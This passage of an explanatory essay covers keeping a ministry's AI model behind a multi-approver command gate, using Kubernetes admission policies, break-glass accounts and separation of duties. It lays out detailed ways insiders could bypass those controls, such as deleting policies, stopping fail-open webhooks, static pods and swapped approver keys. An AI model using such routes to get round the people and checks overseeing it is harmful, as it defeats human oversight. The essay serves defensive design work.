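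The first five keys pose a separate problem, because no approvers exist yet to vouch for them. In the ministry, the five officials could meet, compare short fingerprints of their public keys, and sign the complete table. An outside body could keep a copy. Each later change would need enough signatures from the approvers already in the table, so the outside body could check the whole history. A gate administrator could still alter the program that reads the table.

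Quorum enrolment also doesn't limit the power to appoint approvers. If a minister can dismiss three officials and name three loyal successors, the remaining approvers may feel obliged to enrol them, since the ministry's own rules make them the right people to enrol. To prevent this, the rules would have to give approvers grounds to refuse, or someone outside the minister's control would have to make the appointments.

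The last defence, a display that shows approvers exactly what they are signing, matters for enrolment as well as commands. A request labelled "replace a colleague's lost phone" could contain an administrator's key, and the approver would see only a string of characters that means nothing by itself. She needs to compare it with the string on her colleague's new device, preferably face to face, because an administrator who controls the ministry's email or phones could send her a false string. Busy officials may skip this step, especially when the request looks routine.

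An accurate display of the command is a safeguard only if the approver holds the key enrolled in her name. Someone who has falsely enrolled their own key in her name will see the correct command and approve it anyway.

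## Admission controllers and policy written as code

Personal keys do not stop a cluster-admin from replacing the gate, but Kubernetes lets an organisation write rules that block particular changes, whoever requests them. An admission controller applies these rules by accepting, altering or rejecting a requested change before Kubernetes stores it. In a practice called policy as code, engineers write the rules as text that a program evaluates, so colleagues can review and test them like other code.

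The ministry might begin with a rule that only signed gate images may run beside the model. An image is the packaged file from which a container starts, and its signature shows that the people responsible for releases approved that exact file. The rule would stop a cluster-admin from starting an altered gate, unless the cluster-admin could remove the rule first.

### How Kubernetes handles a change

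When an engineer asks Kubernetes to run a new version of the gate, the request goes to the API server, the program through which people and other software change the cluster's central description. The API server authenticates the request (establishes who sent it), then checks whether the sender's role permits the action. The cluster-admin role permits every action, so this check never stops anyone who holds that role.

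*Kubernetes Admission Controllers*, a guide from the makers of the policy tool Kyverno, describes the next step, admission. Mutating controllers run first and can alter the request, for example by filling in settings that the engineer left out. Validating controllers run second and can only accept or reject the request. Because validation comes last, nobody can use a mutating controller to swap the gate's image after the signature check.

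If any controller rejects a request, the request ends, according to the Kubernetes documentation. If every controller accepts it, the API server checks the object's format and writes it to etcd, the cluster's database. Other parts of Kubernetes then start or stop containers to match the stored description.

The role check depends on who is asking and what kind of action they want. An admission controller can also read the contents of the request, such as which image a container would use. In a standard cluster, admission is the only step in this sequence where a rule can refuse a cluster-admin's request.

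### Writing the signed-image rule

Kubernetes runs containers in small groups called pods. It also divides a cluster into namespaces, which are named sections that can have their own rules. Suppose the ministry keeps the gate and the inference server in one namespace. Write p for a pod that someone asks to create there, I(p) for the digests of the images it would use, and pk_B for the public key of the ministry's release team. The rule accepts p if and only if

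> for every x in I(p), Verify(pk_B, x, s) = 1 for some available signature s.

The ministry could enforce this with an admission webhook. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* defines webhooks as HTTP callbacks, so the API server sends the request over the network to a separate program and waits for a reply. The webhook's configuration lists which requests to send, where to send them and how long to wait. The program, which usually runs in the same cluster, decides on each request according to a policy. Kyverno and OPA Gatekeeper both supply such a program, so the ministry would only have to write the policy. Webhooks suit signature checks because the program often has to fetch extra information about the image.

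Kubernetes also has built-in policies, written in a small language called CEL, that the API server evaluates itself. A built-in policy can't fetch a signature, but it can check each image against a set A of approved digests written into the rule, so the condition becomes I(p) ⊆ A. This needs no separate program or network connection, but somebody has to edit A for every release, and the check then relies on that person's judgement instead of the release team's signature.

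A third option is ImagePolicyWebhook, a built-in controller that uses an outside service to decide whether to trust a pod's images (GoLinuxCloud, *Allow Trusted Images with ImagePolicyWebhook*).

Whichever method the ministry chooses, the rule must cover every container in the pod. A pod can also have init containers, which run before the ordinary ones start, and ephemeral containers, which engineers attach for debugging. *KEP-5793*, a 2026 Kubernetes design document, includes a sample rule against containers with special privileges, but the rule checks only ordinary containers. A later sample in the Kubernetes announcement of the same feature checks all three kinds. If the signed-image rule followed the earlier sample, an administrator could run an unsigned program in the gate's pod as an init container.

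A signed image can also run with the wrong settings. If the gate reads k and the table of public keys from a separate object in the cluster, a cluster-admin can set k to one without changing the image. The ministry could put both settings inside the signed image, or write a second rule that rejects changes to the settings object.

The inference server's image must also be signed to start under the rule, so a cluster-admin could use it to start a second inference server with a network route that bypasses the gate. Preventing this would require further rules that fix the number of inference servers, protect the network settings, and cover every namespace from which a pod can read the weights.

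### When a webhook cannot be reached

A webhook works only while the API server can reach the program behind it. When it can't, the webhook's configured failure policy determines whether the server lets the request through unchecked (failing open) or rejects it (failing closed).

OPA Gatekeeper fails open by default, according to Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*. While its webhook is down, nothing enforces its rules, and a later audit has to find any objects that break them. An administrator could therefore get around the signed-image rule without deleting it, by stopping Gatekeeper briefly and starting an altered gate, which would keep running after Gatekeeper returned. The audit might report the altered gate, but the gate could have forwarded a command by then. ImagePolicyWebhook's defaultAllow setting likewise determines whether it fails open or closed.

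*Securing Admission Controllers*, guidance from the Kubernetes project's security group, describes the trade-off in making a webhook fail closed. Attackers can no longer bypass the webhook by disabling it, but deployments fail whenever it is down. The group suggests that critical rules fail closed and less important ones fail open. The signed-image rule is critical, and having it fail closed would cause the ministry only modest disruption, because the gate already running would continue to work.

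A webhook can do much more harm when it covers too much. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* describes an outage reported by the company Jetstack. An automatic repair replaced the machines running a webhook's program. The webhook failed closed and covered a broad range of requests, so the API server rejected the requests that would have restarted the program. The ministry could avoid this by limiting its webhook to the model's namespace and running the webhook's program in another.

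### The self-protection gap

The signed-image rule is an object in the cluster, so a cluster-admin can delete it, start an altered gate, and then put the rule back. Ordinary webhooks and policies cannot prevent the deletion, because Kubernetes does not apply them to requests that change webhook configurations or admission policies. *KEP-5793* calls this the self-protection gap.

Kubernetes makes this exception so that people can still correct or delete a faulty webhook through the API server, even if the webhook rejects every other change. In an outage like Jetstack's, engineers can recover by deleting the webhook's configuration and letting its program restart. The same exception lets a dishonest cluster-admin remove the ministry's rule.

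Kyverno's policies are a different kind of object, and webhooks can act on requests to change them, so the ministry could have Kyverno block anyone from deleting its policies. This would prevent accidental deletions, but a cluster-admin could first delete Kyverno's webhook configuration or replace the Kyverno program with one that accepts everything. The security group advises letting only cluster administrators change the configuration or the program. That keeps out developers and other users, but not the cluster-admin, whom the ministry is trying to constrain.

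Policies stored in the cluster take effect only after someone has created them and the API server has loaded them. When engineers build a new cluster or recover one from a backup, the API server may accept requests before it enforces these policies. An administrator who controls the recovery could use that interval to start an altered authorization gate.

### Policies loaded from files

Kubernetes 1.36, released in 2026, introduced a remedy called manifest-based admission control. The API server reads some of its policies from files on the disk of a control-plane machine, which runs the cluster's central software, instead of from the cluster's database. Nobody can see or change these policies through the API server, so the cluster-admin role alone gives no power over them.

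According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, the API server reads its policy files when it starts and is not ready for requests until it has loaded them all, which closes the gap between startup and enforcement. If a file is invalid, the server doesn't start. Once running, it watches the files for edits and keeps the old policies unless the new version is valid, so a mistake during an update does not leave the cluster unprotected.

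Policies loaded from files can also apply to requests to change other policies. The same guide gives an example policy that blocks updates to and deletion of any admission object with a "protected" label. The API server also stops a cluster-admin from removing the label first and then deleting the object, because removing the label is itself an update and the rule checks the object as it was before the update.

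The example does not stop a cluster-admin from adding new policies. The risk is limited, because a new validating policy can only cause more refusals, and a new mutating policy runs before the signature check. But the cluster-admin could block legitimate changes and then cite the disruption to the ministry's work as a reason to invoke emergency access.

An engineer can correct a bad policy by editing its file, so there is not the same danger of a lock-out. The developers also considered adding explicit prohibitions to the role system, which only grants permissions, but this would have required a major redesign. If they had compiled the rules into the API server, every organisation would have had to build its own version. Existing tools can restore deleted policies automatically, but they leave a gap between deletion and repair.

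The feature is still new. It was in alpha in version 1.36, and administrators had to switch it on. Kubernetes (2026) announced on 26 August that it had reached beta in version 1.37, and the project's list of optional features shows it on by default from that version. Upgrading protects nothing by itself, because the API server reads such files only if somebody supplies them. Version 1.37 is the latest release as of October 2026, and Kubernetes plans to release 1.38 on 16 December. Before declaring the feature stable, the developers want feedback from at least two organisations that use it in production, and steady use over at least two releases. There is therefore little public experience of how well it works against a determined administrator.

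The files also have limits that affect the signed-image rule. A policy in a file can't refer to other objects in the cluster, and a webhook in a file can't use the cluster's internal service addresses. The ministry could write the approved digests into the file, which would let the API server do the whole check itself. Alternatively, the ministry could call a signature-checking service outside the cluster, but that service's administrators would then become part of the trusted computing base. Or it could keep Kyverno in the cluster and use the files to protect Kyverno's program, policies and webhook configuration. Listing the digests is probably best for a gate that changes only a few times a year, because it leaves the fewest components for an administrator to attack.

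### Who controls the files

The Kubernetes announcement claims that platform teams can now guarantee that a cluster-admin won't remove their basic policies, "accidentally or otherwise". This is true only if the cluster-admin can't edit the policy files on the control-plane machines. Anyone with root on one of those machines can remove a policy by editing its file, and the API server will load the new version without a restart.

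On a cluster that the ministry runs itself, a cluster-admin may be able to get root on a control-plane machine by starting a privileged container there. Such a container has extensive rights over its host, and the Kubernetes security group warns that it can break out of its isolation. The files should therefore also forbid privileged containers. The announcement includes a sample rule that does so but exempts kube-system, the namespace for the cluster's own components. A cluster-admin can normally create pods there, so they might still be able to reach the files if the ministry copied the sample unchanged.

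Many organisations use configuration-management tools to copy files to their machines. Whoever controls such a tool can change the rule everywhere without logging in to any control-plane machine. A large cluster may run several API servers, each reading its own copy of the policy files. Kubernetes does not keep these copies the same, so an administrator could weaken the rule on one server and send a request there. Each API server publishes a hash of its current file-based policies, and monitoring software can compare these hashes to find a server that differs from the rest. The comparison helps only if the administrator doesn't also control the monitoring software.

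In a managed cluster, a cloud provider runs the control plane. Datadog Security Labs note that customers should not be able to reach the control-plane network, even with cluster-admin rights. The provider's engineers would then control any policy files, so the ministry's own cluster-admins could not remove the rule by themselves. However, the ministry can't put files on the provider's machines either, so it can use the feature only if the provider offers a way to add them.

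The ministry would also have to trust the provider. The provider's engineers probably have little interest in one region's payments, but a leader with enough influence over the company might persuade it to change a policy file. The owner of the ministry's cloud account could more easily run a copy of the weights in a second cluster, where the policy files do not apply.

### Exemptions that keep the cluster working

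Providers sometimes exempt their own components from customers' webhooks. AWS's *Admission Webhook Protection* describes this practice in EKS Anywhere, a version of Kubernetes that customers run themselves. A file on the control-plane machines lists requests that customers' webhooks never receive. Amazon's managed service, EKS, uses the same mechanism. The exemptions exist because a faulty webhook can block an upgrade or stop the cluster's networking software from recovering. EKS Anywhere customers have to switch the exemptions on, and AWS recommends doing so for every production cluster.

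Some of the exempt requests create pods in kube-system for DaemonSets, which run a copy of a program on each machine, and for ReplicaSets, which keep a chosen number of copies running. A webhook that checked only pods would therefore miss an unsigned program that a cluster-admin started through either one in kube-system. The program could then send commands to the inference server unless the network rules prevented it.

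The ministry could reduce this risk by having its webhook check the DaemonSets and ReplicaSets themselves, since AWS describes exemptions for only a few of these, mainly networking components. It could also use a built-in policy, since the exemptions AWS describes apply to webhooks. Neither measure would stop someone who controls the exemption file from adding the ministry's gate to it.

Version 1.37 of Kubernetes adds a smaller exemption. By default, Kubernetes no longer sends webhooks six kinds of request about authentication and permissions, because a faulty webhook could intercept them and block a cluster's sign-in process. These requests don't start containers, so the change doesn't weaken the signed-image rule.

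### Requests to a running model

Admission control protects how the ministry deploys its gate and inference server. The commands that the gate forwards to the model never pass through the API server, so admission controllers don't check them. The table shows how this limit applies to the main things an administrator might do.

| What the administrator does | Can admission control refuse it? | What the ministry needs |
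|---|---|---|
| Starts an altered gate | Yes | The signed-image rule, with protection against its removal |
| Changes k or the key table in a cluster object | Yes | A rule against changing that object |
| Opens a route to the inference server in the cluster's network settings | Yes | A rule against changing those settings |
| Uses Kubernetes to run a program inside the gate's container | Yes | A rule against such connections in the model's namespace |
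| Reads a credential stored in the cluster | No | Fewer people with permission to read it, or storage outside the cluster |
| Starts a container directly on a machine | No | Control over who has root there |
| Changes the gate's memory as root | No | Protection below the operating system |
| Sends a command straight to the inference server | No | Receiving systems that check the approvers' signatures |

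According to Kyverno's guide, the API server calls admission webhooks only for requests to create, update, delete or connect, not for requests to read. So if the inference server accepts commands from anyone with a certain password, and the cluster stores that password, a cluster-admin can read it without triggering a webhook and then send commands directly to the server.

Containers started directly on a machine are a documented exception. Each machine runs a program called the kubelet, which starts the containers that the API server assigns to it. The kubelet can also start pods from files on the machine's disk, known as static pods, without the API server's approval. STIG Viewer's *The Kubernetes kubelet staticPodPath must not enable static pods* (2026), which reproduces a US defence security rule, states that admission control does not apply to these pods and rates the problem as high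 severity. The Kubernetes documentation also lists static pods among the ways to bypass the API server's controls.

Kubernetes uses static pods to start central components such as the API server, so the ministry may need them on its control-plane machines. It can turn them off on the machines that run the model. That would stop a container from creating a static pod through a carelessly shared folder, but anyone with root could turn them back on.

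Admission control also has no effect on containers that are already running. If an administrator starts an altered gate before the ministry adopts the signed-image rule, the rule won't stop it. The ministry would have to check its existing containers or restart them all under the new rule.

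## Break-glass accounts for emergencies

If a ministry closed every route around its gate, a gate failure could lock it out. Nobody could send the model a command on the short list, and the engineers might be unable to sign in and repair the fault. Operators often keep a break-glass account for this situation, an emergency account that skips normal approval so that somebody can repair a failed system. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass. Governments also plan for such accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, includes *Break glass account setup* in its blueprint for secure cloud systems.

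A break-glass account also lets its user bypass the gate without any technical skill, so the ministry has to decide how badly it needs one.

### How often a quorum is available

Suppose each approver is reachable, with a working device, with probability p = 0.9, and that one approver's absence has no bearing on another's. The chance of forming a k-of-n quorum is the chance that at least k of the n approvers are reachable:

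> P(k, n) = C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + … + C(n, n) pⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For the ministry's 3-of-5 rule, the chances of reaching exactly three, four and five approvers are 7.3%, 32.8% and 59.0%, which add up to 99.1%. A rule that required all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

On these figures, the 3-of-5 gate fails about once in 117 attempts, which is a weak argument for an account that bypasses it. The 5-of-5 gate fails two times in five, so staff would soon be using the emergency account every week. A ministry with a 5-of-5 gate should probably require fewer approvals or appoint more approvers before it considers an override.

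The calculation assumes that approvers become unreachable independently. That is roughly true of illness, holidays and flat batteries, but an identity system outage, a phone network failure or a flood that closes the government district can cut off all five approvers at once. If such a shared failure is in progress 1% of the time, the 3-of-5 quorum is available 0.99 × 99.1% = 98.2% of the time, so the failure rate more than doubles. Appointing two more approvers, to make the rule 3-of-7, cuts the failures from independent absences to about 0.02% but does not reduce the shared 1%.

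A yearly average also hides when a quorum is unavailable. The ministry is most likely to want an urgent command during a crisis, and if half of all crises disable the phones that approvers use, the ministry will have a quorum in just under half of crises. The same failure may also keep engineers from fixing the gate.

### Outages that access controls prolonged

On 4 October 2021, a routine maintenance command at Facebook (now Meta) disconnected all its data centres from one another. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that the command was meant only to assess spare capacity on its backbone, the private network that links its sites. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The servers that other computers use to find Facebook then withdrew their own addresses, as they do whenever they lose contact with the data centres.

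The engineers could not undo the mistake remotely because their normal connection had failed, and so had the out-of-band network, a separate route for reaching equipment when the main one is down. Many of their diagnostic tools had also stopped working. The company sent people to the data centres, where security measures caused further delay because the buildings were hard to enter and the company had chosen hardware that is difficult to modify even with physical access.

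Facebook still judged the trade-off worth it, because the same measures protect the company every day and an outage like this should be rare. It promised more testing and drills. Its engineers had long rehearsed losing a whole region, which helped them bring services back without a second crash, but they had never rehearsed losing the backbone.

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes after an automatic update to its bot-detection system reached machines around the world within seconds. On 5 December, a second faulty change cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. In *Code Orange* (2025), the company admitted that its own security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed during both incidents. Some of those systems also depended on each other, so one failure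 disabled several. In November, customers also had trouble logging in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that was down.

Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026), on 1 May, that it had finished its repairs. Most configuration changes now spread gradually, and a program that can't read a new configuration keeps using the last good one. Previously, only a handful of people could use the break-glass routes to override the company's controls, and those routes reached few tools. Cloudflare made them more widely available, built backup authorization routes for 18 key services, and rehearsed with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026.

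Both accounts are good evidence that strict access controls slow repairs, although neither company put a figure on the delay. The outages began with mistakes, so they show how the controls work when everyone is honest. They also suggest why companies tend to give more people emergency access over time. Millions of people notice an outage within minutes, whereas misuse of an emergency route may go unnoticed for months, so a company reviewing an outage has a strong reason to widen access. This may be sensible for a firm that carries web traffic, but a ministry that did the same would give more people a way to bypass its approvers.

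### Microsoft's and Google's designs

Microsoft publishes guidance on emergency accounts for Entra ID, its identity service. The accounts are meant for situations such as a failed phone network or the departure of the last administrator. They also help with a problem similar to the ministry's. If an organisation requires approval before any administrator's rights become active, and all the named approvers have left, its administrators are locked out.

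Microsoft recommends at least two accounts that permanently hold the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in the service. These accounts should use a different sign-in method from other administrators' accounts, so that one fault can't disable both. Their credentials must not expire. *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, a Microsoft training guide, also tells staff to replace the credentials every 90 days and whenever personnel change. The two rules are compatible because staff replace credentials at a known time, whereas an expiry might go unnoticed until an emergency.

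Google's override is narrower. Its Binary Authorization service enforces a signed-image rule much like the ministry's, and Google's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains how to run an image that the rule would block. The requester marks the request as an emergency and doesn't need to sign in to a separate account. Google's *Deploy only what you trust*, which introduced the service, justified the feature by noting that emergency fixes don't always go through the usual release process. Google has a similar control for Borg, the system that runs its own software, where the override is also a backup in case the checking program breaks down.

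| Override | Who can use it | What it skips | Alarm | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's emergency accounts | Authorised administrators, with credentials from fireproof safes in separate places | Sign-in policies and approvals that could block them | A message to other administrators at each sign-in | A post-mortem team that the organisation appoints |
| Google's override for customers' clusters | Whoever submits the deployment request | The rule on which images may run | A log entry, and an alert if the customer sets one up | The customer's incident response team |
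| Google's internal override | A developer who gives a written justification | Code review and build checks before deployment | A notice to the central security team and the service's owners | Usually the developer's own team |

None of these designs requires a second person to approve the override before it takes effect. However, Google's threat detector reports certain uses of the override under "Defense Evasion", a category for attempts to get past security controls, and identifies the account responsible.

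Choosing a reviewer involves a compromise. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, explains that teammates know the work well enough to notice when a colleague keeps opening something he doesn't need. A central team is better at connecting small oddities across departments. Teammates may also be friends of the person they are reviewing, and in the ministry they would probably share a boss.

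### An override that one person can use

If a gate requires k approvals and it takes at least j people to send the model a command through the break-glass account, the gate's effective threshold is at most the smaller of k and j. If one person can use the account alone, the effective threshold is one, whether the gate requires three signatures or five. A leader who fails to persuade three approvers can approach whoever has access to the account. The leader may also be the person who decides what counts as an emergency.

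This is the central objection to break-glass accounts, and it is correct but limited. It matters less in a ministry where a single cluster-admin can already replace the gate, because one person is enough to bypass it there even without an emergency account. Such a ministry might prefer its administrators to use an official override, which raises an alarm, than to quietly change the gate's memory. But once the ministry has closed the other routes, the break-glass account becomes the easiest remaining way around the gate.

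### Splitting the credential

One way to make an emergency account harder to misuse is to require more people to act together. Engineers at Oracle describe an emergency key that takes three people to use. One knows the password to an encrypted file, another knows the password to the key inside it, and a third manages the guarded machine that holds the file. Afterwards they replace the key, so any copy made during the emergency soon stops working.

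Microsoft recommends keeping the credentials for a break-glass account in two safes. Each safe holds everything needed to sign in, so the second makes the account easier to reach in an emergency but doesn't stop someone who can open the first from signing in.

If the backup requires three particular people, each reachable with probability 0.9, all three are available only 72.9% of the time, so the backup would fail far more often than the 3-of-5 gate it is supposed to back up. A second 3-of-5 quorum of five reserve custodians would work better. If absences are independent, both groups fail together less than once in 10,000 attempts, and the effective threshold stays at three. However, the number of trios who could misuse the model rises from ten to twenty.

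A second group of people won't help if the gate's own machines are down. For that case the ministry could keep a spare gate on a separate network and power supply. The approvers keep their keys on their own devices, so they can still sign a command, and somebody can carry the signatures to the spare by hand.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that a coworker's approval of a risky action can replace a longer code review during an incident, which speeds up the repair without letting anyone act alone. They also recommend restricting some emergency access to "panic rooms", places with extra physical security, so that a thief with a stolen password can't use it from elsewhere. Their main worry is that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or someone standing over her desk, and they consider multi-party approval of little value unless people can say no. For the same reason, splitting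 the key among three custodians may add very little if the minister appoints all of them.

Even if the emergency account's key is split among three people, an identity administrator who can give the account a new key doesn't need them.

### Expiry and alerts

Emergency access should end automatically when the emergency does, because people forget to switch it off. On Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers without managing a cluster, a leftover override setting can make every later deployment skip the check. The credential in the safe should not expire, since it has to work whenever somebody needs it.

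Expiry does much less to stop a dishonest administrator. An order to suspend payments takes seconds to send, so a one-hour limit doesn't prevent it. An administrator can also use the hour to install an altered gate that keeps running after the access expires. Google handles this problem by rechecking the jobs on Borg at least once a day, including those started under an emergency override, and notifying the owners of any that break the rules. Such a check would probably find the altered gate, but possibly a day too late to prevent harm.

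Alerts can also come too late, so they mostly help by deterring misuse and giving others a chance to reverse the damage. Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues warn in *Deploying Code*, another chapter of the Google book, that adversaries may exploit an override, and conclude that every use should raise an alarm and be audited quickly. They add that uses must be rare, or reviewers will be unable to pick out the malicious ones.

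Who receives the alert matters more for the ministry than for a company. Microsoft's alerts go to other administrators and Google's go to its security team, so the recipients work for the organisation whose leader might be behind the misuse. A minister who ordered an engineer to use the account could also order the security team to ignore the alert. The alert should therefore also reach somebody the minister can't dismiss, such as a national audit office or a court. An administrator might also be able to suppress the record behind the alert, which is a separate problem.

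An emergency can also stop an alert from getting through. Microsoft suggests sending alerts by email and text message, but one of its examples of an emergency is a phone network failure, when a text might not arrive. The alert needs a route that doesn't depend on whatever has failed. An administrator could also misuse an account during a drill. Microsoft recommends testing each account at least every 90 days and telling the monitoring staff beforehand, which for two accounts means about eight sign-ins a year that nobody will find alarming. Having an outside observer at each drill, with a list of the planned actions, would make misuse harder.

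### Repair rights and command rights

The most promising reply is to limit what the account can do. Root access gives its holder both a repair right, which allows them to restore a service or shut it down, and a command right, which allows them to get a gated command to the model. The ministry's emergencies will mostly require the repair right. In the Facebook and Cloudflare outages, engineers needed to reconnect a network or undo a faulty change, and issuing a command like an order to suspend a region's payments would not have helped them.

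The ministry could build an emergency tool that can restart the gate, reinstall the gate's current approved release, shut down the inference server, and disconnect the server from the network. One person could reasonably hold these powers, because none of them sends the model a command. This design follows Barrett and colleagues' advice to give administrators small, specific functions instead of an open session on a machine. Small functions also produce better records. A log entry showing that somebody opened a session reveals little about what they did in it, and a knowledgeable insider can evade many of the tools that record sessions.

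Going back to an earlier software release may bring back old security holes, as Joyner, McCune and colleagues point out in *Design for Recovery*. An old copy of the gate might also contain a dismissed approver's key or an outdated record of used approvals. The tool should therefore reinstall only the current release and leave the key table and the record of approvals unchanged.

Shutting down the model can also do harm. If it handles all the ministry's payments, turning it off stops them all, which is worse than the order that needed three signatures. A person who can do this alone has considerable leverage. But everyone would notice a shutdown at once, and others could restart the system, so it seems less dangerous than a secret command. The ministry can reduce the danger further by keeping staff who know how to make payments without the model.

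A tool with four functions can repair only the failures its designers expected. Facebook's engineers had never rehearsed the failure they faced in 2021, and a ministry will sometimes need to give somebody root to fix a fault that nobody foresaw. It can still avoid giving that person command rights. The ministry would first shut down the model and disconnect its server, then open the gate's machine to the repairer. Somebody else would compare the gate's program and settings with the approved release before the ministry reconnected the model.

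A payment system that checks the approvers' own signatures provides a second barrier, as long as the repairer has no rights over it. But the weights are still exposed if the repair includes the machines that store them.

Some emergencies may still call for a gated command when neither the approvers nor the reserve custodians can form a quorum, for example if thieves are emptying accounts during a national blackout. In that case, the ministry could let payment staff freeze transfers by hand for a day. This would be slower than using the model and would cover less, but it would not require an account that lets one person order the model to do anything on the list.

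## Dividing administrator rights among several people

No matter how tightly the ministry limits its emergency account, somebody still has to update the gate, the cluster and the identity system. The ministry can arrange this work so that nobody does it alone. Separation of duties gives different parts of a task to different people. Dual authorization holds an action until two people have approved it. Either can raise the effective threshold above one, but only if it covers every route to the model.

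### Origins in banking and accounting

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One, separation of privilege, is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Different people or organisations can keep the two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open the lock. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. This protection depends on the lock being the only way in, and a person with root can bypass the ministry's three-key gate without using any of the keys.

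David Clark and David Wilson brought the accountants' practice of dividing duties into computer security in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. A company that buys goods might have different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. A clerk who invents an invoice then needs a colleague to invent a matching delivery. They also proposed a rule for administrators, that anyone who can certify a program for use must not be able to run it. By analogy, the people who maintain the ministry's gate should not be among its approvers.

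Both ideas appear in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue from which US federal agencies choose their security measures. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces the entry on separation of duties. The entry advises organisations to assign different support functions to different people, and to ensure that those who administer access controls do not also administer audits. It also advises them to consider all their systems together, because one person may hold conflicting duties on separate systems.

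Five entries in the catalogue call for dual authorization. The main one covers privileged commands, which for the ministry would include opening a root session or copying the weights. Another, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, covers changes to chosen components, such as the gate's program and key table. According to Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, a third covers moving or deleting audit records. The other two cover deleting backups and wiping storage media. NIST last updated the catalogue in August 2025 and did not change any of these entries.

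NIST's entry on changes requires both people to be skilled enough to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved, so a manager who can't read the code doesn't qualify. NIST also suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and warns organisations to consider the risk of delay when public safety needs an immediate response. Each organisation decides which commands and components to cover, so a ministry could adopt dual authorization for its personnel database and still give one engineer root on the gate's machine.

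### Counting the people on every route

A route is any way of getting a command to the model, such as collecting three signatures, replacing the gate, or copying the weights and running them elsewhere. Write m(r) for the smallest number of people who can complete route r. The effective threshold, E, is the minimum over all routes:

> E = min { m(r) : r is a route to the model }

The ministry's official route has m = 3. If any one person has root on the gate's machine, that access is a route with m = 1, so E = 1. If the ministry requires two people for every administrative route, E rises to 2, but one forgotten route, such as an old cloud account with a single owner, brings it back to 1.

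Separation of duties can backfire when each role is enough to defeat the gate. Suppose one engineer has root, cluster-admin, the cloud account and the right to deploy code, and the ministry divides these roles among four people. Any one of them can still defeat the gate, so E is still one, and a leader looking for a compliant engineer now has four people to ask. Dividing roles helps only if no one can defeat the gate alone. The ministry would need to split the power to change the gate itself, for example by having one engineer prepare a release and another install it, with neither able to do the other's part.

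The count must also include people, not roles. Suppose every change to the gate needs one approval from the platform team and one from the security team. An engineer who moves between the teams and keeps her old rights can give both approvals, which brings E back to one. The same happens if she has two accounts and the deployment tool counts each as a person. An identity administrator might create the second account for that purpose.

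Some routes combine administrators with approvers. Suppose the gate requires three signatures, and an identity administrator can replace one approver's key before anybody notices. He can then supply one signature but still needs two dishonest approvers for the others, so this route takes three people, as many as the official one. If he is also an approver, he can supply two signatures himself and needs only one accomplice.

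### Who can change the two-person rule

A deployment tool might require two engineers to approve each change. One engineer signs and submits the change, and a second reads it and signs the same digest. The tool checks that the signatures belong to different people and installs exactly the file they signed. No engineer has root during ordinary work, because only the tool can make changes.

Someone also administers the machine that the deployment tool runs on. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the problem with the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it means checking whether O'Hara has access, whether he can change the list of people who do, whether he can change who controls that list, and so on. If one person can switch off the deployment tool's second check, the rule has not raised the effective threshold.

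Saltzer and Schroeder describe two ways of controlling changes to permissions. Under hierarchical control, each permission has another permission that governs it, forming a tree. Whoever controls the top can grant themselves anything below it, so requiring two people is most important there. Under self control, each permission specifies who may change it, as with a key table that changes only with the existing approvers' signatures. Both arrangements still need protection from people who can alter the records directly.

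The ministry could partly protect the tool's machine, at the top of the tree, with physical measures. It could divide the machine's password into two halves, keep each half in a safe that a different person opens, and lock the server room with two keys. Any work on the machine, which should be rare, would then require two people to be present.

Once the two people have opened a root session, however, the person at the keyboard can do anything. The other person has agreed only to the session and must follow every command in real time to prevent misuse. Approving an exact change instead gives the second person more time to read it and leaves a record of what both approved. The ministry should use joint sessions only for work that it cannot specify as an exact change in advance.

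### The arithmetic of collusion

An invented example shows how much a second person might help. Suppose each person at the ministry has a 2% chance, independently of the others, of being corruptible, meaning willing to help send an unapproved command. The ministry has five approvers and twelve administrators. With p = 0.02, the formula that gave the chance of reaching a quorum also gives the chance that at least k of n people are corruptible.

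The chance that exactly three of the five approvers are corruptible is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², and adding the chances for four and five brings the total to about 0.008%. If any of the twelve administrators can act alone, the chance that at least one is corruptible is 1 − 0.98¹², or 21.5%. If they can act only in pairs, at least two must be corruptible. Subtracting the chance that exactly one is (12 × 0.02 × 0.98¹¹, or 19.2%) leaves 2.3%.

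The last column of the table shows the opposite extreme from independence, a 2% chance that a shared commander gives an improper order and everyone obeys.

| Who must cooperate | If people are independent | If everyone obeys one commander |
|---|---|---|
| Three of 5 approvers | 0.008% | 2% |
| Any one of 12 administrators | 21.5% | 2% |
| Any two of 12 administrators | 2.3% | 2% |
| One administrator from each of two teams of six | 1.3% | 2% |
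| Any two of 4 administrators | 0.23% | 2% |

If each person's corruptibility is independent of the others', the two-person rule cuts the risk from administrators by a factor of about nine. But a corruptible pair of administrators is still about 300 times as likely as three corruptible approvers, so the ministry would gain almost nothing by adding approvers. Cutting the number of administrators from twelve to four reduces the risk tenfold. Withdrawing administrator rights when a task ends has a similar effect, because fewer people hold them at any moment.

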